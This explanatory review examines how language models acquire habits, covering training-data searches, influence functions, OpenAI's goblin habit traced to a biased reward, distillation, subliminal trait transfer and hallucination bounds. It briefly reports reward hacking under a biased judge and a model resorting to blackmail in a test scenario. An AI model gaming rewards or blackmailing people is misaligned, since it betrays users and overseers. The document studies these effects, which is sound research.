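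Two thirds of the stories contain some combination of "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", but only 26.5% contain "Elias". Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* wrongly reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two thirds of them.

No published study appears to have tuned Olmo 3 again without the 3,053 stories. *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, which Hamilton co-wrote later in 2026, measured repetition in over a million poems but did not search training data for its cause.

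Evidence on the web is becoming harder to interpret. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that the software engineer Daniel May noticed that hardly anyone had searched Google for "Elias Thorne" before late 2025. The character now appears in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, so a future search of web text will find many mentions of him, much of it in text written by chatbots.

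### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen behaviour, whatever words the example contains, so a researcher does not have to guess which word to count. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Suppose that training has found the parameters *θ̂* that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, where the loss *L*(*z*, *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts example *z*. Let *f*(*θ*) be the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of "lighthouse" at a certain point in a story. The estimated change in *f* from removing *z* and training again is

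Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*).

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on *z*, is the direction in which removing *z* would push the parameters. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around *θ̂*. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement larger in directions where the other examples constrain the parameters less. The first gradient converts this movement into a change in *f*.

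In a simple model with one parameter, the formula is inaccurate for a few data points but accurate for many. Suppose the parameter estimates the average of *n* numbers, and the loss is half the squared error. The best estimate *θ̂* is the mean, *H* is 1, and the formula predicts that removing a number *z* changes the estimate by (*θ̂* − *z*)/*n*. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 lowers the mean by 1.33, but it actually falls by 2, to 3. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction would be off by only 0.1%.

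More data doesn't make the predictions more accurate if the researcher removes a large share of it. Suppose a dataset has five zeros and five tens, again with a mean of 5. The predictions for the five tens add up to a fall of 2.5, but removing all five lowers the mean by 5. With five million of each, the predicted fall would still be half the actual one. Removing every lighthouse story could resemble this case, because the stories are a tiny share of the tuning data but may be a large share of the data that affects this one choice.

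Adding up separate effects also misses cases where either of two sources is enough to produce the habit, as with the imaginary poems and self-help pages, because each source scores low by itself.

A language model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to be related to an answer in meaning, not just in wording. But a document's influence fell almost to zero when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order, an effect that a keyword search would not reveal.

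The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Real training stops early, and different seeds lead to different parameters. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues showed that for neural networks the estimates often match the results of retraining from scratch poorly. They better match the effect of training the finished model a little further without the example while keeping it close to its original parameters. That effect doesn't establish whether the habit would have arisen if the example had never been in the training data.

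Researchers usually test these methods by retraining a model many times on random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted outputs with the actual ones. The results for language models have been mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most of its tests. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write that existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method traces each example's effect back through every training step, and in small experiments, including some on fine-tuning language models, it predicted the retrained outputs almost perfectly. It takes a lot of computation, because it has to go back through the whole run for each behaviour studied, and its predictions are for retraining with the same random seed.

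The older methods could at least produce a shortlist of stories that may have affected the lighthouse habit. They might find stories about solitary caretakers that contain none of the 11 words, or show that some lighthouse stories weakened the habit. Researchers would still have to retrain the model to check the shortlist.

### The goblins

OpenAI had much better access when it investigated a habit of its own models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common the words were.

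The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing it. ChatGPT users could choose among personalities, each produced by a system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as per response elsewhere.

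This concentration was evidence against a general trend on the web as the cause, which should have affected all responses more evenly. The prompt alone might have caused it, though, since a model told to be playful could mention goblins without any special training. But the prompt couldn't explain why goblins had become more common from one model to the next.

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at each task. OpenAI compared the scores of attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of attempts at the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored attempts with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

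Comparing attempts at the same task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but it doesn't control for other differences between the attempts. Text with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI also did not report the size of the score difference. A closer test would replace the goblin with a plain word, leave the rest of the text alone, and score it again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewritten answers. Whether the reward favoured the goblins or the playfulness may not matter much for the model's behaviour, because a model that receives higher scores for texts with goblins can learn to write about goblins in either case.

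Goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to about 0.03% without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, and it concluded that the style had transferred from there to the others. Some other change in training could in principle have raised both rates, and only a run without the reward would rule that out.

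The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's attempts as examples for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a reward has made goblins more common in those attempts, the next model learns them as ordinary good writing. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without that prompt, as one would expect if the habit had entered the training data.

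A separate experiment supports the idea that a biased reward can produce such a habit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a preference for certain wording to a judge's scores and compared the result with a run without that preference. On both datasets tested, the unbiased score eventually stalled or fell while the biased score kept rising. When this began varied considerably between runs, so a developer who checked too early could easily miss the problem.

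An outsider could have counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers and shown that they were concentrated under the Nerdy prompt, but everything after that required private records. OpenAI knew the order of events and could read the score of each attempt, measure the habit during training, and search the next model's data, so it could trace the habit through each step from the reward to GPT-5.5. Hamilton and Mimno had the tuning data for one of the four models. For the stages that used rewards or preferences, they had the texts but no measurement of how training on them had changed the model.

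OpenAI's account still gives no goblin rate for a model trained after the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training and instead received an instruction about goblins in OpenAI's coding tool. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that drop shows only how much the prompt contributed, because withdrawing a prompt doesn't retrain a model. Even a large fall in a retrained model's goblin rate would not separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, since OpenAI changed both.

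### Why removal is stronger evidence

Almost any pattern will turn up somewhere in a corpus of several billion documents, so finding one is only weak evidence that it caused a habit. Failing to find a pattern is often more informative. The novels contain almost no one called Elara, so Olmo can't have learned to favour the name from novels of that kind. The lighthouses in the same novels are not evidence for or against the novels as a source.

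A search also can't establish whether the habit or the data came first. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained goblins because an earlier model already mentioned them often, so they were an effect of the habit and probably also caused it to reappear in GPT-5.5. The same may be true of the stories in Olmo's tuning data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote many of Olmo's SFT answers. If either also wrote the stories about Elara, the search has found where Olmo could have learned the name but not where the habit of using it began.

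Removing the stories and training again would show whether the habit depends on them, which a search cannot do. This would not require a new base model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies whether one can detect that a model has seen particular text, uses a suitable design. It starts from a published checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and compares a treated model with a control, using the same settings for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in both.

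A test of the lighthouse habit would repeat Olmo 3's tuning without the 3,053 stories, and again without 3,053 other stories of similar length written for similar requests, with several seeds for each. If lighthouses became much rarer only in the first case, the stories would be a cause of the habit in Olmo, and the most common setting in the new model's stories would show whether another favourite had replaced the lighthouse. If lighthouses stayed just as common in both cases, Hamilton and Mimno would have found the wrong documents, or only some of the right ones.

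## Habits passed from one model to another through synthetic data

Olmo may have picked up its tendency to use the name Elara from other models, which wrote many of the answers in its tuning data. Synthetic text can pass a habit from one model to another in at least five ways.

| Route | Which models come to share the habit | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on a rival's answers | The teacher and that student | The teacher's rare quirks and sentence patterns, appearing with SFT |
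| Several developers reuse a tuning set that one model wrote | Every model tuned on that set | The same quirks in unrelated developers' models, absent from their base models |
| A model judges answers during training | Models with the same judge | More of something the model already wrote, with no copied phrases |
| Models' text reaches the web | Models trained on later crawls | A habit already present in base models, growing with the date of the crawl |
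| People pick up models' words | Models trained on later human text | The same words becoming commoner in unscripted speech |

The transfer of habits is easiest to document when models share fine-tuning data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) reports that OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned it partly on GPT-4o's answers. Another model fine-tuned on that data could pick up GPT-4o's phrasing even if its developers never used GPT-4o.

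Training on the outputs of a rival's commercial model is harder to document because it usually breaks the rival's terms of use. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, and Jang and colleagues cite 2026 reports by both companies of attempts to collect outputs for that purpose. These are the companies' own accounts, and even if they are right, the collection of outputs doesn't establish which habits, if any, the competing model took from them.

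### Mistaken identity

When a chatbot identifies itself as another developer's model, this is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation than it may seem, because a base model can learn how ChatGPT introduces itself from transcripts people posted online.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's other habits without adopting its name. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B on answers by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's answers have an unusual tendency to become despairing when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The student picked up a milder form of this habit and also identified itself as Gemma. Conmy then removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name, and trained again. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its answers were just as negative. A model that gets its own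 name right may therefore still have learned a good deal from a rival.

Sentence structure seems to be a more durable trace. Jang and colleagues replaced each word of an answer with its part of speech, counted sequences of three to five of these labels, and compared a model's counts with those of several possible teachers. Some teachers write much like everyone else, so the method also measures how close the other candidates are to each teacher, as a null baseline, and looks for a student that is unusually close.

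The method was tested on 12 public models descended from two Qwen models that had been distilled from DeepSeek R1. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without new R1 answers. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on two sets of mathematical prompts and two sets of conversational prompts, and correctly did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models before distillation. But R1 was the right answer for all 12 descendants, and they came from only two parents, so the result is closer to one or two independent successes than to 12.

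### Habits in the use of tools

Models that work as agents also have habits in which tools they call, such as a search of an airline's bookings. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from eight developers on simulated customer-service tasks. Two competent models will often call the same tool because the task requires it, so the team excluded any tool that every successful model used on a task. For the remaining, optional tools, the team measured how often each model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in using or skipping a tool.

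The thinking version of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, agreed with Claude on 82.6% of these choices. That is slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (81.0%) and well above GPT-5 (71.3%). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi-K2 inherited its behaviour from Claude. But the version that doesn't think before answering agreed on only 70.2%, the third-lowest rate among the 16 models from other developers. Either the two versions had very different training, or the measure depends heavily on how a model is run.

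Their controlled experiment is better evidence that distillation can have this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 200 of Claude's recorded attempts at such tasks and measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, whose outputs were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Measure | Similarity to Claude, before and after | Similarity to R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools and habits of sequence and reuse | 0.59, 0.72 | 0.64, 0.59 |
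| Overall shape of the tool calls | 0.42, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.59 |

On the overall measure, the student became more like both its teacher and R1, presumably because it had learned to do the tasks and competent agents resemble one another. Without R1 as a control, the increased similarity to the teacher would have looked like copying. Only the measure that isolates unforced choices distinguished the teacher from R1. However, the experiment has only one student, and its training and test tasks came from the same family of benchmarks, which makes copying easy to detect.

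A student model may also make its teacher's most common choices even more often than the teacher does. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming agent trained on Claude's recorded work. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but less evenly.

### Subliminal learning

In all of these cases the habit was visible in the student's training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a habit can also pass through text that doesn't show it, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model and never received the instruction. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't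 Have to Say It like That* that such students then named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting point. A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose that the model's number output is *a* + *b*, that its liking for owls is *a*, and that both parameters start at 0. Setting the teacher's *a* to 1 raises both its liking for owls and its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to match that output. Gradient descent moves both of the student's parameters equally, to 0.5, so its liking for owls also rises to 0.5, although no training example concerned owls. If the student's liking for owls depended on a third parameter instead, the same training would leave that liking at 0.

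The general argument works in the same way. Let *Δ* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *JΔ*. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

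*Δ*ᵀ(*J*ᵀ*JΔ*) = |*JΔ*|² ≥ 0.

Since a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The result covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different table *J*, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appeared with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9%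 with no system prompt.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that how strongly full fine-tuning passes on a preference depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student trained with the smallest possible set of added parameters named it 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Developers often have that much tuning data, so using full fine-tuning doesn't rule out the effect in real products.

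### Does the effect cross between families?

Whether subliminal learning could explain habits shared by different developers' models depends on whether it works without a common starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small base models whose training histories are public. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, compared with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column includes only the runs that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect.

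| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but the effect is usually small without one. Transfer between different models was much easier when the student learned from the teacher's probability for every possible next token, and it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs under those conditions. Much of this transfer probably depended on the probabilities of animal names, because leaving them out sharply reduced it in one version of this training. Developers often train their small models on a larger model's probabilities in this way, but a rival who can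 see only the text of the larger model's answers can't.

Skills follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated requests, which were written by a copy of the model that was good at counting letters. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family showed essentially no gain from the same kind of data, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task could raise its score to 80.9%.

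Developers often train models on web pages that another model has rephrased, so habits passed on through ordinary prose matter more than those passed on through lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Compared with a student of an unprompted teacher, its preference for the teacher's animal was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but less than four points higher for elephants, wolves and owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins ("vicious bullies"), the preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the effect with tigers and a Llama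 model. In both studies, the teacher and student were the same model.

Habits, even ones close to opinions, seem to pass between model families through prose after careful filtering. In another experiment, Conmy trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 answers from Qwen3.5 9B, which tends to deny documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Another model searched the answers for anything sensitive about China and found only four, which Conmy removed. The trained Llama still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, compared with about 1% for Llama before this training and 44% for Qwen.

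The transfer may not be strictly subliminal, since the remaining text may contain clues that the filter missed. Conmy mentions that Qwen's answers about politics in general could be responsible. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which teacher models with a favourite country or religion answered ordinary requests. The preference passed to other model families even after filtering, but people and models reading the filtered answers could often find traces of it. For instance, a teacher told to love the United Kingdom might mention rain more often without naming the country.

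*Imprinting* (2026) describes a case where such clues are hard to imagine. Two teacher models answered the same exam questions correctly without mentioning safety, but one tended to accept risks to people and the other tended to avoid them. The student models trained on those answers differed in the same way.

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's habits from unrelated data, is probably not the main reason why models from different developers share habits. The signal in unrelated data is weak when teacher and student have different starting points. A developer who trains on a rival's answers is also unlikely to have filtered out visible habits, such as frequent mentions of lighthouses, so the student can learn these directly. Subliminal learning better explains habits that persist within one model family or among the many products that start from the same open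 model.

The transfer of habits through synthetic data complicates the test that would remove lighthouse stories from Olmo's training data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering a trait out of tuning data often works poorly, and Conmy found the same with another trait. A Nemotron model resorted to blackmail in an artificial test scenario in about 5% of runs, and in about 26% after training on Gemma's answers. Deleting Gemma's role-playing answers, the suspected source, made no difference. Replacing them with another model's answers to the same requests lowered the rate to 8.7%. If Olmo still wrote about lighthouses after 3,053 stories were deleted, the rest of the text from the model that wrote those stories could still be the cause.

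### Judges that choose but do not write

A model can also pass on a preference by choosing between texts that others wrote. The closest experiment to this uses a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues tested. They took public datasets of paired answers and calculated how far an instruction to love owls shifts a model toward the answer that raters preferred. If *P* is the model's probability for an answer without the instruction and *P*′ its probability with it, the score of a pair is

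*w* = log(*P*′(preferred) / *P*′(rejected)) − log(*P*(preferred) / *P*(rejected)).

Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs could make owls more frequent in its stories. The result may apply to AI judges, but the method deliberately keeps the most biased pairs, in one dataset only the top 5% of those with positive scores. An ordinary judge with a slight bias would have a weaker effect per pair but would affect far more pairs. In these experiments, the model that scored the pairs was also the student.

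The model talkie picked up the habit of writing listicles from its Claude judge, which shows that a judge can change a habit in a model from another family, at least when the habit is visible in the answers being judged. A judge can only reward what a model already writes some of the time, so it is more likely to explain a change in how often a habit appears than a name the model would never have produced.

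### Chatbot habits in human writing

Text written with chatbots now appears in sources that developers treat as good human prose. In *em—ergence of the em—dash* (2026), Czuma counted em dashes in the discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site where health researchers post papers before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 4.2% of these sections contained at least one. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

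Czuma checked whether em dashes were already becoming more popular by splitting the earlier papers at an arbitrary date in 2021. The share differed by only 0.13 percentage points between the two groups. Dash use also stayed essentially flat in acknowledgements and data statements, which few authors would ask a chatbot to polish, and eight words associated with chatbots became more common over the same period. The study can't establish the cause of the increase, but chatbots are by far the most likely cause. The delay may reflect slow adoption and perhaps newer models, since GPT-4.1 used more em dashes than the older GPT-4o in Freeburg's essays.

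Papers from 2025 contain more em dashes than papers from 2021, so a base model trained on the newer papers may use more of them before any tuning. The size of the difference depends on the source, because some databases remove em dashes. Czuma found that PubMed, the largest index of medical papers, preserves such punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts.

Some text that sounds like a chatbot may come from people who have absorbed its style. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that found an abrupt rise in ChatGPT's favoured words in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. If habits spread this way, removing machine-written pages from a corpus won't remove them, and comparing models with recent human writing will understate how unusual the models are.

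### Training repeatedly on model output

One might expect habits to grow stronger when each generation of models learns from text written by the last. The best-known case for this is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lost the rare parts of the original distribution, an effect known as *model collapse*.

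Sampling alone can make a rare feature disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose that 1% of stories are set in a bakery and that each generation of models learns only from 200 stories written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 200 is set in a bakery is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, no later generation can learn about bakeries.

The main reply is that nobody deletes the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse doesn't occur when synthetic text accumulates alongside the real text. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates some average, such as sentence length, from equally large batches of text, and that one batch adds sampling error with variance *v*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *t* generations the variance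 is *tv*. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only one *t*-th of the pool and moves the estimate by only one *t*-th of its error. The total variance is then

*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*v*. After ten generations it is 1.55*v*, compared with 10*v* under replacement. Developers do keep their old crawls, so full collapse is not a likely account of today's models. Accumulation only limits the damage from random error, though. If every generation's text leans toward lighthouses because raters like them, that lean doesn't average out.

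Model collapse by itself would not make different developers' models alike. Imagine two isolated lines of models that each start by naming a character Elias in 55% of stories and Clara in 45%, then drift by chance until only one name is left. Each line has a 55% chance of ending with Elias, so the probability that both end with the same name is 0.55² + 0.45², or about half. If both lines learn from a common pool of each other's stories, they will end with the same name. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Generated Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found that this kind of exchange can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models' performance on shared tasks more uniform.

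### Telling copying from independent convergence

The easiest test is to compare dates. If a model older than the supposed source has the habit just as strongly, the source is not needed to explain it. The relevant date is when each kind of training data ends, which may be long before the model's release. Researchers can also test a false date, as Czuma does. If a habit jumps between yearly versions of a model from 2022 to 2024, they should check that it did not also jump between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

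A shared rare error is stronger evidence that one model learned from another than a shared common habit is. If 90% of unrelated models compare time to a river, and 95% of models that learned from a particular teacher do, then finding the comparison in a model multiplies the odds that it learned from that teacher by 95/90, or about 1.06. If 1% of unrelated models make a certain mistake and 30% of the teacher's students make it, finding the mistake multiplies the odds by 30. The mistake has to be one that models would not make on their own, such as an invented book title, rather than a tempting wrong answer on a test. It must also have been absent from the web before the teacher's release, or both models may have learned it there.

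Researchers can estimate how much of a corpus is synthetic without knowing which model wrote the synthetic text. *SynthSentry*, a tool by Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), combines measures of how varied a corpus's vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how closely several small models agree on how predictable each document is. It ranked test corpora by their share of synthetic text even when that text came from a family of models it had not been calibrated on. The tests were small, and a high score does not show which habits the text carries.

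Where the tuning data is public, the most direct test is to keep Olmo's requests, have a different model or people write all the answers, and tune the same base model on each set. If the lighthouse appeared only with a particular teacher, it would be an artifact of that teacher's text. If it appeared with every teacher, including the human one, copying during tuning could not be the reason.

Apart from the comparison with older models, none of these tests works well for a habit as old and widespread as comparing time to a river, because both the human text and nearly every possible teacher have it.

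## Arguments from the training objective and the architecture

A researcher can work out what the training objective or the network's design would do to any model, whatever its training text, instead of searching for the source of a habit.

To show that a habit is intrinsic, researchers must do more than find that it persists across several corpora. They must also derive it without relying on the subject matter of the training text, though they can use statistics of the text, such as how many facts appear only once. The derivation must rule out some possible results, unlike Freeburg's theory of em dashes, which fits both high and low rates. A controlled test should then confirm the prediction in a network that web text can't have influenced, such as an untrained one or one trained on invented data.

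### The pull toward probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained to predict the next word. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding only requires shifting each letter back, so sensible and senseless messages should be equally easy to decode.

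They argued that a next-word predictor will nevertheless do better on sensible messages. By Bayes' rule, finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the coded text fits a candidate message, and the second measures how probable that message is as ordinary text. In a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message but the right one, so the second makes no difference. A trained network rarely rules out every wrong message. If the first factor is ten times as large for the right message as for a rival, but the second is 100 times as large for the rival, the network favours the rival by ten to one.

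GPT-4's results in 2023 matched the prediction. It decoded 51% of probable sentences encoded with a shift of 13, but only 13% of improbable ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing the order of words in a list, it got 97% right for probable sentences and 53% for improbable ones. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

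GPT-4 was also much better at a cipher with a shift of 13 than at one with a shift of two. The larger shift is about 60 times as common online, partly because forum users hide spoilers with it. The objective of learning from examples makes the more common cipher easier, and the corpus determines which cipher that is. If forum users had settled on a shift of two, GPT-4 would presumably have been better at that.

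If the cause is imperfect decoding, a model that decodes better should show a smaller effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model did better than older ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

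The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared at first, but it returned when the tasks became harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". An effect can also remain when accuracy is nearly perfect. The model got at least 99.9% right when forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it needed far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

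More recent tests have found a similar effect in other tasks. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that were worded like riddles but had no trick, and the models looked for one in 49.7% of cases. When *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in tables, models answered questions about the tables less accurately, even though the reasoning required was the same. Stronger models did better, but the gap remained. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), models that transcribe images of text tended to correct scrambled words. Telling one of them, Qwen3-VL 4B, to copy every mistake reduced the additional errors caused by scrambling from 2.04% to 1.07%.

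These tests are less useful for identifying a cause, because a model may have memorised particular riddles or facts. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Models were no more accurate about the findings of frequently cited policy studies than about those of obscure ones. They did worse when a finding was counterintuitive, and were right only 39% of the time about a famous study of fining parents who picked up their children late from day care. A surprising conclusion may be an improbable sentence even when the study is well known, so these results fit the argument about probable answers better than an explanation based on familiarity alone.

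The argument still needs a more controlled test, such as training two small models on text that differs only in which cipher is common, then checking whether the easier cipher differs between them while both still do better on probable messages. The original experiments also used a temperature of zero, at which the program always picks the most probable token. Even a slight preference then determines the output every time, so this setting may account for part of the effect.

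### Why base models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation begins with *arbitrary facts*, which no rule can predict. For example, no one can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

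The key quantity is the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. It indicates how often a model will be asked about facts that were not in its training data. The reasoning comes from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If you record ten birds, and two belong to species you have seen only once, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 2/10.

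Let *s* be the singleton rate, *N* the number of training examples and *E* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It covers only the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, and it equals the difference between their total probability under the model and in the distribution that produced the training data. Pretraining pushes *δ* toward zero, because if the totals differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

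For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers. The table gives the bound for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | No useful bound (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

So the common summary that a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 20% is roughly right for very large datasets but not for small ones.

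The proof treats the model as a classifier that calls a statement true if the model assigns it a high enough probability. For a person missing from the training data, nothing distinguishes the true birthday from the 364 false ones, so no classifier can do well. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus small corrections. The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular architecture. The corpus affects the result only through its statistics, so this derivation meets the first half of the standard.

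In a controlled test, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) trained very simple models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often they repeated the facts. The models predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate as low as 50% only because the models with many once-seen facts were also poorly calibrated. None of the models had seen web text, so web text can't have caused their errors.

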